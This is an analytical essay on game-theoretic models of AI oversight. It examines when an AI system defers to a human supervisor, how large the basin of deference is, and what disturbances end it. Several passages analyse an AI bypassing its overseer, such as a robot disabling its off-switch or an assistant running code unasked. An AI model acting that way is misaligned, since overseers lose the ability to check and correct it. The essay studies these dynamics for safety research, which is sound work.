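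The objection applies even if the AI system remains very uncertain about U. Suppose U still has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, but almost all of the spread comes from facts that neither party knows, and the part that only the human knows has a standard deviation of 0.25. Waiting is then worth 0.0000018, as in the last row of the table, because its value depends on how much her answer would change the AI system's estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U. With other sources available, a robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

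Defenders of the approach can answer that some uncertainty about preferences will always remain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how an AI system might learn from a human's messages, each a choice between two options. In their running example, the system learns how much butter she likes in a risotto, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a system that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Systems that kept a probability distribution over her tastes sometimes did, and how accurately they approximated it made little difference.

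Benavoli and colleagues point out that choices can never fully reveal a utility function, because many functions imply the same ranking. This does little to preserve deference, because to predict whether a human will veto a new recipe, the AI system needs to know only whether she prefers it to the old one, not by how much. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if the communication required for deferring lowers utility at all, a system with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes.

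Designers could keep an AI system artificially unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of U. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but uncertainty beyond that level made it less useful, and more so when it had more actions to choose from.

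Preferences also change, which makes old knowledge less reliable. Suppose an AI system has reached σ = 0.25, and each week without new information adds 0.01 to the variance of U. With costs of 0.01 and the mean still at 1, asking becomes worthwhile again after 28 weeks if the human still checks. By then she may have received no requests for half a year. Deference is an equilibrium again, but the pair is near play/trust, which is also an attractor. If the AI system treats preferences as fixed, it won't start asking again at all, because its σ will stay low while the real risk grows.

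### When each side knows something the other does not

The most promising reply is that a human may know things about the situation that the AI system does not, however well it understands her preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, test this with two players who want the same thing but see different facts. A user asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields 0:

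| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

The assistant knows these payoffs exactly, so it has nothing left to learn about what she wants. If it always waits, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Private information therefore still gives the assistant a reason to defer, but only with modern code. In that case, her answer raises the payoff by 2.5 on average, so asking would still be better if the combined losses from it were smaller than that. With legacy code, the best policy is to bypass her, even though she is perfectly rational and waiting doesn't reduce the payoff.

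Garber and colleagues also prove a result that bears directly on fully updated deference. If the human observes nothing relevant that the AI system does not already know, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the system never waits for her. The same holds if she can tell it everything she observes. In the file example, one message giving her version number would be enough. The human's private information therefore protects deference only while the system lacks it, and a company that gives its assistant better access to its users' systems is removing that protection.

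Giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant defer more either. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to wait when it has one type of code and run the other at once, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes this more selective policy possible, and under it she can infer from a request which type of code the assistant has. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

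*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) restores uncertainty about preferences and adds a penalty for each request. In its example, a warehouse robot detects a partly collapsed shelf bracket that its operator cannot see. Retrieving an item at high speed would be worth −840 to an operator who cares about toppled stock, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its operator cares about this, and a request lowers the payoff by 100. If she understands a request as a warning, the robot should ask when that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12%.

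In this game, learning what the human wants can *strengthen* the reason to ask. The expected gain from a policy of asking when the shelf is unsafe is 96 per decision if the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she cares, and 222 once it is sure that she does. The gain falls to zero if the robot instead learns that she does not mind. But this result depends on the robot in Tong's model being able only to act or ask, so that it needs the operator's authority, rather than her knowledge, to stop the action. A robot that knew both the hazard and her preferences, and could call off the retrieval itself, would avoid the full loss of 840 without losing 100 by making a request.

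The robot loses even this reason to ask if she ignores what a request implies. Before any warning, she puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects the retrieval to be worth +49 on average and lets it proceed. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, which is play/trust again. Tong describes two ways out over repeated rounds. She can learn from accidents, and in this example each unsafe retrieval has a 90% chance of an outcome that a sound shelf would never produce. Or the robot can ask anyway. It loses 100 on a request that she disregards at the time, but the request leads her to step in from the next round on. This second route is better than never asking if the chance that she cares exceeds the earlier 12% threshold divided by the discount factor on future rounds, which is about 13% for a discount factor of 0.9.

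## How large is the basin of attraction, and how is it measured?

A few requests that the supervisor at first ignores may or may not restore deference, depending on where the pair is relative to the separatrix, the boundary between basins of attraction. In the one-state game, an exact formula gives the position of this boundary.

### The boundary in the one-state game

The boundary passes through the saddle, the point where both players are indifferent, at x = c_h/L and y = c_a/L. To find the rest of it, divide one replicator equation by the other. Time drops out, and what remains describes the path alone:

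dy/dx = y(1 − y)(Lx − c_h) / [x(1 − x)(Ly − c_a)]

The terms in y can now go on one side and the terms in x on the other. Since (Ly − c_a)/(y(1 − y)) equals (L − c_a)/(1 − y) − c_a/y, both sides integrate to logarithms, and the following quantity stays constant along every path:

[c_a ln y + (L − c_a) ln(1 − y)] − [c_h ln x + (L − c_h) ln(1 − x)]

Two curves through the saddle have the same value of this quantity as the saddle. Learners move away from the saddle along the first curve and towards it along the second, which is the separatrix. With equal costs, the first curve is the diagonal x = y, and the separatrix runs from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right.

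When the cost ratio r = c/L is 0.1, the saddle is at (0.1, 0.1). An AI system that asks 5% of the time will end up deferring if the human checks more than 17% of the time. If it asks only 1% of the time, the human has to check more than 33% of the time. The same figures hold with the roles reversed, so a high rate on one side can make up for a low rate on the other.

### Shares of the square

With equal costs, integrating along the separatrix gives the share of all starting points that lead to deference:

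1 − (1 − r)(1 − πr cot πr)

The formula puts the basin's share of starting points at exactly half when r = 0.5 and at 97.0% when r = 0.1. Numerical integration of the boundary confirms the second figure. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) studied the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. They found that 73.64% of starting points lead to the equilibrium with the larger basin, and the formula gives the same number at r = 1/3.

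For small r, the share that leads to the unsupervised equilibrium is about 3.3r². Halving the costs or doubling the loss therefore cuts that share to roughly a quarter.

In their gridworld, Overman and Bayati set the penalty for an unsafe action at 50 and the costs of asking and overseeing at 0.1 each. If we apply those values to a single risky decision, L is 50 times the chance of harm, and the basins are as follows:

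| Chance of harm if unchecked | Cost ratio r | Share of starting points that lead to deference |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.05 | 99% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.4% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25% | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0% |

At a 0.2% chance of harm, L equals the cost of asking and deference stops being a strict equilibrium. Between 0.2% and 0.4%, deference is still an attractor, but it has the smaller basin and the lower payoff because L is less than the sum of the two costs. With equal costs and a shared loss, the equilibrium with the higher payoff always has the larger basin, but this is not guaranteed for games in general.

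### Where learners start

A share of the square is a probability only if every starting point is equally likely. Panageas and Piliouras assume this to avoid presuming anything about the players' initial beliefs, and they note that their method works with any other distribution. We usually know something about AI systems and their supervisors. A developer may have trained an agent to work without interruptions, and its users may have bought it so that they would not have to watch it. If both habits start below 20%, with every combination in that range equally likely, only about 43% of these starting points lead to deference at r = 0.1, compared with 97% for the whole square.

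The gridworld players had a much easier start. Both began by intervening about half the time, which put them near the centre of the square. From there, with the same penalty and costs, a pair facing a single risky decision reaches deference whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.4%, and the chance of harm from a step onto lava is far higher. So it isn't surprising that the players learned to ask and oversee near the lava, and their success is only weak evidence that a pair starting with neither habit would learn them.

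Averages over the square can hide this problem. Panageas and Piliouras propose weighting the payoff at each equilibrium by the size of its basin. In the smart-lock case, 2.6% of starting points lead to the unsupervised equilibrium, and the weighted payoff is −6.7, close to the −6 of deference. If the loss there were 320 instead of 32, that equilibrium would contribute only 0.09 to the average loss instead of 0.84, because its basin shrinks faster than the loss grows. The average would therefore greatly understate the loss to a company whose agent never asked in the first place.

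A basin can also be measured by the distance from its equilibrium to its boundary, instead of by its volume. At r = 0.1, if both habits decline together from full deference, both must fall below 10% before the system moves to the unsupervised equilibrium. If only the human lapses while the AI still asks 90% of the time, the boundary is at a checking probability of about one in a billion. In the model, deference therefore survives almost any lapse on one side. But the equations assume that even a habit this rare keeps producing experience to learn from, and in practice a supervisor who checks one request in a billion will never check any.

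A complete lapse is worse still because, under replicator dynamics, nobody can ever try an action that is initially absent, as Golman and Page (2009) point out in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*. If a company replaces its supervisor with a script that approves everything, y is exactly zero, and the AI will learn to stop asking however large L is. States like this lie on the edge of the square, which has no area, so they don't reduce the 97%.

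The speed of return near an equilibrium doesn't measure the size of its basin. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees return water to the air, which helps keep the climate wet enough for them. The forest regrows if tree cover is above a critical level and otherwise dies back to savanna. As the climate dries, the critical level rises and the forest's basin shrinks. Yet the forest recovers from a small loss just as fast as before, so its recovery speed doesn't reveal that a larger loss has become dangerous.

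The oversight game does better in this respect, because the return to deference does slow down as the loss L falls towards the costs. But speed can also change while the basins stay the same. If the loss and both costs double, every lapse fades twice as fast, yet every starting point stays in the same basin because the boundary depends only on the ratio of cost to loss.

### Different learning rules, different basins

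All the shares so far assume replicator dynamics. Every rule in the table below has the same two strict equilibria as attractors, and each moves a player towards whichever action currently pays more. Even so, they divide the square differently. The figures are calculated for r = 0.1:

| Learning rule | Share that leads to the unsupervised equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Best response: players switch at a steady rate to whatever is best at the moment | 1.1% |
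| Gradient ascent on the probabilities x and y | 2.0% |
| Replicator dynamics | 3.0% |
| Gradient ascent on the log-odds of x and y | about 6% |
| Replicator dynamics, with an AI that learns far faster than the human | up to 10% |

The learning rule in the fourth row is closest to how Overman and Bayati trained their gridworld players. When an action is rare, this rule slows down more than replicator dynamics does, so the action takes longer to recover and may not recover before the other player gives up.

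The last row shows the effect of unequal learning speeds. Suppose the AI asks half the time and the human checks 5% of the time. Checking is worthwhile for her, but asking is not yet worthwhile for the AI. If both learn at the same speed, checking rises past 10% before the AI has stopped asking, and the pair reaches deference. If the AI learns more than about 18 times as fast, it stops asking before checking reaches 10%, and the pair ends up at play/trust. In the limit where the AI learns infinitely faster, only the human's starting point matters, and deference is lost whenever she initially checks less than 10% of the time.

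Golman and Page prove that best response and replicator dynamics have identical basins in any symmetric game with two actions. Their result concerns a single population in which everybody has the same role, so there is only one probability to follow, whereas the oversight game has two, one for each player. The rules in the table still lead to the same equilibrium when both players start with the same probability, because every path then leads to deference if that probability is above r and to the unsupervised equilibrium if it is below. They lead to different equilibria when one habit is strong and the other weak.

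Golman and Page construct a family of three-action games in which the share of starting points from which best-response and replicator dynamics reach the same equilibrium shrinks towards zero. The third action is the best response at almost every starting point, although neither of the two stable equilibria includes it. Best-response players therefore move towards it first and then switch to the second action. Under replicator dynamics, an action grows if it does better than average, even when it isn't the best available, and the first action grows from the start until it has displaced the others.

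Golman and Page concede that games of exactly this form are unlikely to arise in the real world. They offer a more natural example with four actions, a version of the Stag Hunt that adds predators and naive players for them to prey on. When the gains from cooperation and predation are large enough, best-response players nearly always end up playing safe on their own, while replicator dynamics nearly always leads to cooperation. Their erratum corrects two theorems about when such divergence can occur, but not the three-action result. Real supervisors also have more than two options, such as skimming a request or passing it to a colleague. Agreement between learning rules in a two-action model is therefore weak evidence that they would agree in practice.

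Even with two actions, no single learning rule is always best. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent Without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) compares gradient descent with replicator dynamics in games where one function tracks every player's incentive to switch. It shows that in small games of this kind, gradient descent gives the better average result if and only if the equilibrium with the higher payoff is also the risk-dominant one, the safer choice for a player unsure what the other will do. In the oversight game, deference has the higher payoff and is risk-dominant whenever L exceeds the sum of the costs, which is consistent with the 2% and 3% in the table.

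### Step size

A developer can change a basin of attraction by changing how far an agent moves its estimates at each update, without changing the game or the kind of learning rule. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* for two learning agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent remembers the last round and estimates the long-run value of each action. After each batch of rounds, it moves its old estimates a fraction α of the way towards the newly learned ones. With α = 1 it switches immediately to whichever action now looks best, and with a small α it switches only after the new evidence has outweighed the old.

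For some payoffs and discount factors, the game has both a cooperative equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates until either defects, and one in which both always defect. The value of α doesn't affect which equilibria exist, but it changes how often the agents reach each one. Martucci and colleagues attribute this to the gap in value between the action an agent might switch to and the one it would abandon. Under gradual updating, the agent with the larger gap tends to switch first. Lowering α therefore favours cooperation for some payoffs and defection for others. The analysis is exact only in the limit of very small steps, but in simulations it remained a good guide at intermediate values of α.

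The same mechanism works in the oversight game. Suppose a pair is at ask/trust in the smart-lock case, where the AI would gain 3 by switching to play and the human would gain 29 by switching to oversee. Whoever switches first determines the outcome, because the other then has no reason to switch. With α = 1, and with each player skipping some updates at random, each is equally likely to be the first to switch alone, so half of such pairs reach deference. (If both switch at once they land on play/oversee, where the odds are again even.)

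When the step size α is very small, the outcome also depends on how strongly each player initially prefers its current action. If these preferences are drawn at random from the same range, the human switches first about 95% of the time, because the evidence for checking is nearly ten times as strong as the evidence for playing. But when L is 5 and both costs are 3, the AI would gain 3 by switching and the human only 2, so smaller steps reduce the chance of deference from a half to a third.

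Changing both players' step sizes doesn't always change the size of the basin. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, trained agents on the Stag Hunt by ordinary policy gradient from a 21 × 21 grid of starting points, and 27.0% of these led to cooperation. When they increased the learning rate to match the larger early updates of another method, the share was 27.2%. If the steps are small enough that learning follows a smooth path, scaling them equally for both players changes only the speed along that path. The other method, which takes into account how a partner will learn, changes the path and raised the share to 42.6%.

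### Measuring basins in larger systems

A real deployment may involve several agents, many kinds of decision and more than two actions, so its possible states can't be drawn as a square. Three methods extend the analysis to such cases, each with a different trade-off.

One approach is to look for more conserved quantities. Panageas and Piliouras find them for networks of players in which every link is a coordination game between two groups. Each quantity compares how far the two groups' behaviour is from the mixed equilibrium, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The conserved quantity of the oversight game is a special case. On the separatrix, the AI's probability of asking and the human's probability of checking are equally far from their saddle values by this measure. So when one probability is above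 its saddle value and the other is below, both end up on the side of whichever is further away.

For a star-shaped network, where one central player deals separately with several others, Panageas and Piliouras find enough conserved quantities to predict the outcome from any starting point without simulating the path. A supervisor who checks several identical AI agents at the same rate forms such a star with them. The replicator equations then keep the difference between any two agents' log-odds of asking constant, so either all of them learn to ask or all of them learn to stop. An agent that rarely asks can lead the others to stop asking by making checking less worthwhile. These exact results depend on replicator dynamics and on games with the right structure.

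A Lyapunov function requires less. This is a quantity that moves in only one direction as the players learn, like the height of a ball rolling downhill. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) uses one to prove that learners in a class of congestion games can never approach the worst equilibrium unless they start there. The worst equilibrium in those games is the top of a hill. In the oversight game the unsupervised equilibrium is the bottom of its own valley, so the same argument cannot rule it out, but it can show which starting points are safe. The Lyapunov function here is the shared expected payoff, which never falls as the players learn, and which differs from its value at the saddle by

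L(x − c_h/L)(y − c_a/L)

This expression is positive in the rectangle where both habits are above their thresholds. To leave the rectangle, the players would have to pass through a state where the expression is zero, so the payoff would have to fall. Every starting point in the rectangle therefore leads to deference. At r = 0.1, the rectangle covers 81% of the square. By the corresponding argument, another 1% leads to the unsupervised equilibrium. These arguments don't cover the remaining 18%, most of which leads to deference under replicator dynamics.

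The guarantee is cautious, but it covers every rule in the table above, whatever the relative speeds of the two players, because it requires only that each player shifts smoothly towards the better action. The 81% is therefore more useful than the 97% to a developer who doesn't know how supervisors learn.

Larger systems rarely have a known Lyapunov function. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) lists several numerical ways to construct one, for example as a sum of squared polynomials, but warns that these direct methods are usually inefficient in high dimensions and underestimate the basin. Bichler and colleagues add that the classical theory assumes smooth, unconstrained motion, whereas learning agents move in discrete steps and often settle on the boundary of the feasible set, as they do in both corners of the oversight game.

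The remaining method is sampling. Menck and colleagues define the *basin stability* of a state as the probability that the system returns to it after a random disturbance, which need not be small. They estimate it by drawing starting points at random from a chosen region, simulating each one and calculating the share that return. The standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), where S is the true share and T is the number of trials. With 500 trials, it is below 0.023 however many variables the system has. Menck and colleagues applied the method to networks of 100 oscillators with three variables each. As the links became more random, the synchronised state became easier to maintain according to the standard test, which is based on small disturbances, but its basin stability fell.

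Sampling estimates rare failures less precisely. If 97% of starting points return to the attractor, 500 trials give a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is small next to 97% but about a quarter of the 3% that fail. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that 3% takes more than 3,200 trials. The result also depends on the region the starting points are drawn from, and Menck and colleagues suggest replacing uniform disturbances with a more realistic distribution.

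Each trial also needs a complete run of learning, which takes a lot of computation for neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran 25 trials per method on a cooperative cooking game, and the median final score was zero for every method. The highest average was 4.77, and most of it came from a single run that scored 117. Measurement is harder with human supervisors, because nobody can reset a person's habits between trials. Any estimate for a real human-AI pair has to come from many people, who differ in how they learn, or from simulated people, whose learning rule is an assumption.

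## What kinds of disturbance end deference?

Basin stability treats a disturbance as a random jump to another point in the square. Real disturbances have particular causes, and some move the basin boundary rather than the pair. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, sort abrupt changes in the climate by mechanism. An attractor may lose its stability, noise may knock the system out of its basin, or conditions may change too fast for the system to keep up. In oversight, a developer can also simply replace an AI system overnight, and an employer can replace a supervisor.

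### A jump in behaviour

Suppose that r = 0.1, the AI asks 95% of the time and the human checks 95% of the time. The developer then releases a retrained system that asks only 5% of the time. By the separatrix formula, the pair recovers if the human checks more than about 17% of the time, as she does here. At first she starts to check less, because checking isn't worth her effort when the AI asks less than 10% of the time. But she gains only 0.05L per decision by not checking, whereas the AI gains 0.85L by asking. By the time the AI asks 10% of the time, her checking has fallen only from 95% to 94.9%, and after that both rise.

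The pair also recovers if a new overseer checks only 5% of the time while the AI asks 95% of the time, because she soon finds that checking prevents much harm. But if the new overseer and the retrained system arrive in the same week, asking and checking both start at 5%. Neither is then worthwhile, and the pair ends at play/trust.

The company can avoid this by spacing out the two changes. If the overseer changes after the release, the pair recovers as long as asking has climbed back to about 17% by then. Reaching 17% takes about a quarter as long as returning to 95%, so the company has to wait between changes, but not for a full recovery.

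Recovery is slow close to the boundary. If both habits drop to 11%, the pair still returns to deference, but it takes more than four times as long as after the retraining alone, because both players are almost indifferent near the saddle. A second disturbance is then more likely to arrive before the pair has recovered from the first.

### A change in the game

The boundary can also move even if neither player's behavior changes. Rarer hazards lower L, and longer or more technical requests raise c_h. If checking takes five times as much effort and asking takes the same effort as before, checking is worthwhile only if the AI asks at least half the time.

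A less competent overseer has a similar effect. If she catches only a share q of harmful proposals, asking and checking together prevent a loss of qL instead of L, so the cost ratio rises from r to r/q. At r = 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.2 if she catches half of the harmful proposals. If she catches fewer than a tenth, the ratio exceeds 1 and there is no deference equilibrium.

A pair already at the deference corner stays there until the ratio reaches 1, so its behaviour doesn't show that the ratio has risen. But a higher ratio reduces the size of disturbance the pair can recover from. At a ratio of 0.2, the retrained AI that asks 5% of the time returns to deference only if the overseer checks more than 45% of the time, instead of 17%.

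Better AI may erode the overseer's competence. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person whose skill grows with practice and decays when she delegates tasks to an AI system. She delegates more when the system's work looks better than her own. The model has two attractors, one with high skill and little delegation and the other with low skill and heavy delegation. It has only one attractor if the share she delegates is fixed.

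In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a more skilful AI system enlarges the low-skill basin. Suppose a person and the AI system both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the default rate of decay, she enters that basin when she delegates more than a third of her tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, she enters it when she delegates more than 11%. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative, not fitted to data. It describes people who do the tasks themselves, and it applies to overseers to the extent that they keep their judgement by doing the kind of work they check.

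When a change in the game removes the deference equilibrium, reversing the change may not bring deference back. This is called *hysteresis*, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. For example, suppose L = 1, c = 0.1, the unit of time is a week, and both habits start at 99%. Hazards then become so rare that L falls to 0.05, half the cost of asking or checking, and both habits decline. If the old hazards return after 100 weeks, when both habits are at 17%, the pair returns to deference. If they return after 110 weeks, when both habits are at 7%, the pair continues to play/trust in the same game where it used to defer.

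The point of no return in this example comes at about week 107. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) traces such points to the loss of an attractor, the speed of change, and the interaction of the two. Many systems with hysteresis flip back if conditions change far enough in the opposite direction. In the oversight game, no value of L makes the system flip back, because play/trust is a strict equilibrium however large L is.

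### Change that comes too fast

A disturbance can end deference through its speed alone. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate this with a system that is drawn towards an equilibrium moving at a steady speed. The system lags behind the equilibrium. In one dimension, the lag equals the speed of the equilibrium divided by the rate at which the system closes the gap. If the lag exceeds the distance within which the equilibrium attracts the system, the system tips, even though the equilibrium never lost its stability.

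In the one-state game, the deference corner stays fixed while what the overseer needs to know changes. Suppose updates keep introducing unfamiliar kinds of harmful proposal, which raises the share she misses by d percentage points a week, and each week she learns to recognise a tenth of what she misses. The share she misses then settles at 10d percent. If d is 5, she misses half, and the cost ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If d is above 9, she ends up missing more than 90%, and the deference equilibrium disappears.

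If the developer paused after any of these updates and she kept reading requests, she would catch up and deference would be an equilibrium again. She could therefore learn to supervise each version of the system if she had enough time before the next update. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that she learns at the same rate however far behind she is. If she checks less as she catches fewer problems, she will learn more slowly as she falls behind. In one of Ashwin and colleagues' examples, a linear calculation similarly overestimates the speed that the system can tolerate, because the pull of the equilibrium weakens with distance.

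### A new hazard in a safe task

Distribution shift occurs when an AI system meets situations that differ from those it learned from. Suppose a pair has worked for a long time on a task where nothing goes wrong, and occasional experiments keep asking and checking at 1% each. A hazard then appears that makes r = 0.1. Asking and checking are each worthwhile only if the other player does its part at least 10% of the time, so both stay near 1%. If the hazard is instead severe enough to make r = 0.002, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Both rates are already above that, so the pair learns to defer.

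The second figure is the cost ratio for a step onto lava in Overman and Bayati's gridworld. They placed lava on the AI's usual route only after training its base policy, so the experiment tests distribution shift. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. However, the players started by intervening about half the time. With the same penalty and costs, a pair that started by intervening 1% of the time in the one-state game would recover only if the chance of harm exceeded 20%.

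Recovery would also take a long time. At r = 0.002, the two habits take nearly nine tenths as long to rise from 1% to 10% as they do to rise from 1% to 95%. Until they reach 10%, the AI asks and the human also checks on at most 1% of risky decisions. Many accidents can therefore happen before deference recovers, even from a starting point inside its basin.

Without the occasional experiments, the longer a quiet period lasts, the harder it is for deference to recover. In a task with no hazard, the odds of asking and checking halve at regular intervals. Once both habits are rare, each halving roughly doubles the potential loss that a new hazard must pose before deference can recover.

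### Persistent small errors

Supervisors overlook requests and AI systems misjudge which actions are risky, even when nothing else changes. The effect of one such error soon fades, but enough errors at once can move a group from one basin to the other. *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits Foster and Young (1990) with the concept of a *stochastically stable* equilibrium, one where players still spend a substantial share of their time, over a very long run, as the error rate approaches zero. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that when errors are very rare, players of a coordination game typically spend almost all of their time at a single equilibrium.

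If leaving an equilibrium takes k simultaneous mistakes, each with probability ε, the chance of leaving is roughly proportional to ε^k. As ε shrinks, an equilibrium that takes two mistakes to leave becomes far less durable than one that takes ten. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) analyses a finite population in which such mistakes never stop. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, the model selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. Yildiz points out in the lecture slides *Learning* that even a strict equilibrium may fail to be stochastically stable when mistakes persist.

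In the oversight game, deference is risk-dominant if the losses from deviating alone have a larger product there than at play/trust:

(L − c_a)(L − c_h) > c_a c_h

This condition simplifies to L > c_a + c_h. With L at 5 and both costs at 3, deference is therefore a strict equilibrium but not stochastically stable. In two-player games of this kind played within a single population, the risk-dominant action also has the larger basin of attraction. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example with more players in which the risk-dominant action has the smaller basin.

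We can count the mistakes in a model where 15 AI agents and 15 supervisors work in random pairs, with r = 0.1. Each week a coin toss determines whether the agents or the supervisors reconsider what they do. Everyone on that side adopts the best response to the other side's latest behaviour, except that each individual has a 1% chance of doing the opposite.

Agents do better by asking if at least two of the 15 supervisors check, so 14 supervisors would have to fail to check at once to end deference. Two supervisors who check by mistake are enough to end play/trust, because the agents start asking and the other supervisors then start checking. The same numbers apply to mistakes by the agents.

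Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, built a general test from such counts. The *radius* of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that can move the players out of its basin. Its *coradius* is the number needed to reach it from the least favourable state elsewhere. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is the stochastically stable one. Deference has a radius of 14 and a coradius of 2 here, so it passes the test. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) extends the test to learners who adjust their best responses for risk, as a cautious supervisor might.

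The coradius also limits the expected wait for deference, which grows no faster than ε raised to the power of minus the coradius as ε shrinks. Starting from play/trust, the 15 pairs reach deference after about four years on average. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the wait rises to about fifteen years, because the pairs need mistakes to leave play/trust. Once they reach deference, it would take more than 10^25 years for independent mistakes to end it.

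For larger groups the wait can be very long. With 100 agents and 100 supervisors, 11 supervisors would have to check by mistake at once, and the expected wait is about six million years. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, notes that critics soon objected to the unacceptably long transition times that such models imply. Noise this slow can matter in the climate, where Ashwin and colleagues cite a model that switches randomly between warm and cold states about every 100,000 years. But few AI systems will stay in service for even ten years, so the stochastic stability of deference makes no practical difference to a company whose large team sits at play/trust.

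The wait depends heavily on how people work together. Ellison showed that change is much faster when it can pass through nearly stable intermediate states. Suppose the 100 agents and 100 supervisors are split into 20 offices, each with five agents and five supervisors, and nobody works across offices. One mistaken check in an office is then enough to start the move to deference there, because one in five is more than 10%.

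| Arrangement | Mistakes that start the move to deference | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 agents and 15 supervisors | 2 | 4 years |
| 100 of each, working as one group | 11 | 6 million years |
| 100 of each, in 20 separate offices | 1 in each office | 3 years |

Deference in all 20 offices has a coradius of 20 and a radius of 5, so the simple test is inconclusive. Ellison's *modified coradius* subtracts the radius of each intermediate state along the path. When some offices defer and others don't, one more mistake is enough to move to another state, so each of the 19 intermediate states has a radius of 1. The modified coradius is 20 − 19 = 1, which is less than 5, so deference passes the modified test.

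These calculations assume that every mistake is equally likely. Norman recounts that Bergin and Lipman (1996) objected to this assumption, showing that if error rates can differ between states, a suitable choice of rates can select any strict equilibrium. In oversight, the rates probably differ. A tired supervisor can easily skip a check, but she is unlikely to carry one out by accident when nobody around her checks anything.

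The assumption that mistakes are independent is even less safe. If the 15 agents are copies of one model, a single faulty update can stop all of them from asking. That one event has the same effect as 14 or more independent mistakes. If the supervisors reconsider before the developer fixes the fault, they stop checking, and the whole group is at play/trust. A radius of 14 is therefore a poor measure of how well deference would survive a shared fault.

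### Retraining, staff turnover and distribution shift

Retraining is mainly a jump in x. It can also change the game, because a new system makes different mistakes, which may be rarer, or harder for the overseer to recognise. Frequent retraining adds the problem of speed. Random differences between releases act as errors that every copy of the system shares.

The effect of staff turnover depends on how many supervisors leave at once. If 15 supervisors each check 95% of the time and their replacements check 5% of the time, replacing one lowers the average only to 89%, while replacing all 15 at once lowers it to 5%. New supervisors may also take longer over each check and catch fewer harmful proposals, so turnover can raise the cost ratio as well as lower y.

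Distribution shift changes L while both players still have habits suited to the old conditions. It can also lower x if the AI fails to recognise that the new situation calls for a request.

A single release can combine several of these effects. Suppose an update cuts how often the AI asks to 15%, and its supervisor checks 18% of the time. At a cost ratio of r = 0.1, both rates are above the threshold and the pair recovers. But if the supervisor also recognises only half of the new system's harmful proposals, the ratio rises to 0.2, both rates are below the threshold, and deference ends. Testing each change separately would have given no warning, because her lower success rate would have been harmless if the AI had still asked 95% of the time.

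## Will a nearly corrigible AI help to correct its own faults?

In all of these cases, developers alone decided what the next AI system would be like. An AI system could also influence this by reporting its own faults or helping to train its successor. If it wanted its overseers to be able to correct it, it might warn them that the next release would ask too rarely. This would help keep deference stable in a way that the oversight game leaves out.

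### Christiano's argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017) that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. He uses the word in its wider sense, which includes helping overseers stay informed and in control.

The argument starts from how an agent would choose its successors. Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has inherited a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass the distortion on, and later generations may add to it. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if its picture of those preferences is distorted, it may still know that the overseer wants the picture improved, which gives it a reason to help.

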